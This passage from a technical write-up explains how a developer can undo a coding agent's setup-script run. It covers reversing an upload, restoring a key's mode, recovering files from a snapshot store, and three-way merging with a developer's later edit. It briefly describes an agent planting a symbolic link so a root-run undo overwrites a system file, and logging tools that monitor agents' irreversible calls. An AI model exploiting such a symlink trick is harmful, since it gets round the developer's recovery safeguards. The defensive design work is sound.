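**Step (f), the upload.** This request has no inverse, so the developer can only compensate for it with an action that offsets its effect, such as asking the service to delete the registration. The `curl` launch event contains the address, and the copy made after the script ran contains the text that `curl` sent, although the live file has since changed. Deleting the registration wouldn't recall any data the service had already passed on or any notifications it had sent. If the uploaded file had contained a password, the developer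 would have to change the password.

After the undo, the agent may run `setup.sh` again and register the project a second time. *ACRFence* (2026) addresses this problem for agents that resume from a checkpoint. It logs each irreversible tool call, using eBPF monitors for context, and a language model compares later calls with the log. If a new call matches an old one, ACRFence returns the recorded response instead of sending the request again. But it works at the level of tool calls, and here the request is inside a script, so ACRFence would have to replay or block all of `sh setup.sh`.

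Step (d) changed the mode of `deploy.key`. The log contains the old mode, so `chmod 600 deploy.key` restores it without the store. The command doesn't remove any copy that somebody made in the meantime. The server ran as the developer, so it could have sent out the key even at mode 600. If the log shows an outside connection to port 8080 and no evidence rules out a download, the safe course is to replace the key.

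**Steps (c) and (b), the deleted and replaced files.** The log alone would do damage here. The inverse of the rename turns `settings.json` back into `settings.json.tmp`, and the inverse of the file's creation deletes it. The developer would end up with no `settings.json` at all. With the store, one command restores both old files:

```sh
cd /home/dev/app
sudo tar -C /home/.agent-undo/setup-before -cf - old.log settings.json |
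  tar -xpf -
```

Only the part of the command that reads files runs as root. If root also wrote the files, an agent could plant a symbolic link in the workspace and make the undo overwrite a system file. Before running the command, the developer should check that `settings.json` still matches the copy saved after the script ran, because someone may have edited it since. The restored files have new inode numbers and ctimes.

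**Step (a), the file that a person has since edited.** The log shows a write to inode 101 from the developer's editor after the shell's write. Restoring the old version would destroy the developer's change, so the undo tool has to compare three versions:

```sh
t=$(mktemp -d)
sudo cat /home/.agent-undo/setup-before/config.yaml > "$t/before"
sudo cat /home/.agent-undo/setup-after/config.yaml > "$t/agent"
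if cmp -s config.yaml "$t/agent"; then
  cat "$t/before" > config.yaml
else
  git merge-file -p config.yaml "$t/agent" "$t/before" > "$t/merged"
fi
```

If the live file still matches the agent's version, the tool writes the old text back. It writes in place because the script did, which keeps the inode and any other hard links to it. If the live file no longer matches, `git merge-file` takes the changes that turn the agent's version back into the old one and applies them to the live file. Aegis OS uses the same kind of three-way merge to combine several agents' work rather than to undo it.

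In this case the merge fails:

```text
before the script   port: 3000
                    debug: false
after the script    port: 8080
developer's edit    port: 9090
```

The script and the developer both changed the port line, so the merged file contains conflict markers. The developer probably wants port 9090 and the lost `debug` line, but the tool can't determine that and should prompt for a choice. A merge usually succeeds if the agent changed a few lines of a long file and the developer edited a different part.

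A merge without conflicts can still produce incorrect files. *Aegis OS* gives the example of one agent renaming a function on line 1 while another adds a call to the old name on line 40. It proposes running a check, such as a compiler or a test suite, before accepting the merged files.

The merge requires the agent's version of the file. If nobody copied the workspace after the script ran, the 11 bytes that Tetragon or Tracee captured from the write can be used instead. *Tracybot* (2026), a tool that links code to the prompts behind it, takes snapshots of the developer's state just before and just after each agent edit. This separates the developer's changes from the agent's, but only in files that git tracks.

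When all the steps are done, the developer can compare the result with the first copy:

```sh
sudo rsync -anic --delete /home/.agent-undo/setup-before/ /home/dev/app/
```

With `-n`, rsync lists the differences in contents, modes, owners and timestamps without changing anything. The list should contain `config.yaml` and the timestamp of the workspace directory. Any other entry is either a change that the undo missed or someone else's work, and the log should show which.
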